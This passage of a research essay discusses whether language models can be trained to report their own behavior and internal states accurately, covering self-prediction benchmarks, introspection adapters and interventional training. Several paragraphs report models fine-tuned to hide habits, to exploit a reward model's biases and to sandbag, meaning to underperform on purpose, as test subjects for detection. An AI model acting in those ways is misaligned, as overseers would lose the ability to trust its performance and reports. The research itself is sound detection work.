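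The proposal depends on transfer to new kinds of questions, because a model that does well on new kinds of questions about itself can't just have memorized answers or learned cues that work on one task. Binder and colleagues' models showed only partial transfer. They handled new datasets, but the questions concerned the same properties as in training. They struggled to predict longer outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

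In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tried the idea with reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has nine kinds of questions, including how likely the model is to answer a question correctly and whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer. Even strong models make simple mistakes on it. In one example, a misleading statement added to a school mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10. Both models had predicted their answers would stay the same.

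If only 5% of edits change a model's answer, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better a model did than the best fixed guess. They computed the correct answers from each model's own behavior before training, then rewarded the model for matching them. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B all improved on datasets left out of training. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't transfer reliably.

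Zeng and colleagues tested whether models predict their own behavior better than other models do. They trained models to predict how often an edit would change a given model's answer. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each had an advantage in predicting their own behavior, so the result depended on which models were compared.

The reward helps explain this, because it required correct predictions about the model's behavior, and the prompts contained many clues to that behavior. For example, a misleading statement will sway most language models more than a harmless change of wording. A model could earn much of the reward by learning which edits sway models in general, just as Model B can earn a full Brier reward from the length of the question. Transfer doesn't rule this out, because such clues work on many tasks.

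### The same question with different right answers

Researchers can remove the clues by asking different models the same question. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have different known habits, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make every copy describe its own habit. All the copies got the same general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. The right answer depended on the copy, so the adapter couldn't get it from the prompt.

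The adapter also worked on models that had been trained quite differently. On a benchmark of 56 models trained to hide a habit, an automated investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. In tests on Qwen3 models with an adapter, the rate of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without an adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

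The reports were incomplete and sometimes false. One model had learned 52 habits to exploit a reward model's biases. With the adapter, it described 16 of them but never the goal behind them. Two other models had learned *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. With the adapter, they reported sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, but comparable models that didn't sandbag also reported it in 15.8%.

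Causal bypassing remains possible here, because fine-tuning could give a copy both a habit and a separately stored description of it, and the adapter might read the description instead of the habit itself. A habit is also a general tendency of a whole model, whereas an estimate of success changes from one question to the next. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to such an estimate. It fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features encode and how their activations affect one another, using interpretability tools to obtain the correct answers.

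### Varying the state independently of the cues

According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, *Interventional training reduces causal bypass in in-context introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can report an internal signal accurately by using information correlated with the signal instead of the signal itself. Training on interventions reduces the model's reliance on the correlated information.

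The toy example shows why it should. Let x be +1 in the high state and −1 in the low state, and let l be +1 for a short question and −1 for a long one. Suppose the report is ax + bl, where a value of +1 means "90%" and −1 means "30%". Model A has a = 1 and b = 0, and Model B has a = 0 and b = 1. On ordinary questions x always equals l, so the report is (a + b)x, and training can determine only the sum of the weights. If both weights start at zero, they receive equal gradients and end at one half. The report is then accurate on every ordinary question, but if someone flips the state without changing the question's length, the two terms cancel and the report is 0.

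Suppose the researchers flip the state on a tenth of the training questions and train the report to match the *state*, by minimizing the average of (x − ax − bl)². The only solution with no error is a = 1 and b = 0, which is Model A. With so few flips, a − b converges nine times more slowly than a + b. If the researchers flip the state on half the questions, the state is unrelated to length, and both converge at the same rate.

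The reward's target matters as much as the flips. Suppose the researchers flip the same states but reward the report for matching the chance that the *answer* is right. The flips don't affect the answers, so length now predicts correctness better than the state does. The best weights become a = 0 and b = 1, which is Model B. Adding interventions to a Brier reward could therefore weaken the link between the state and the report, which the interventions were supposed to strengthen.

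To tie the report to the estimate, training must therefore use the model's own state as the target and vary that state independently of outside cues. A scoring rule based on correctness doesn't meet the first requirement. Zeng and colleagues' rewards meet it only loosely and barely meet the second.

Developers could infer the target from the model's choices. If a model answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 but abstains when the penalty is 3, the threshold rule for abstaining implies that it is acting on an estimate between 50% and 75%, whatever its real accuracy. Developers could then reward reports in that range.

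Researchers could vary the estimate by teaching different facts to different copies of a model, so that confidence on the same question is high in one copy and low in another. They could also steer the activations that control abstention. Either method might leave another trace that the model learns to report instead, so a fair test would train with one method and check the reports with the other.
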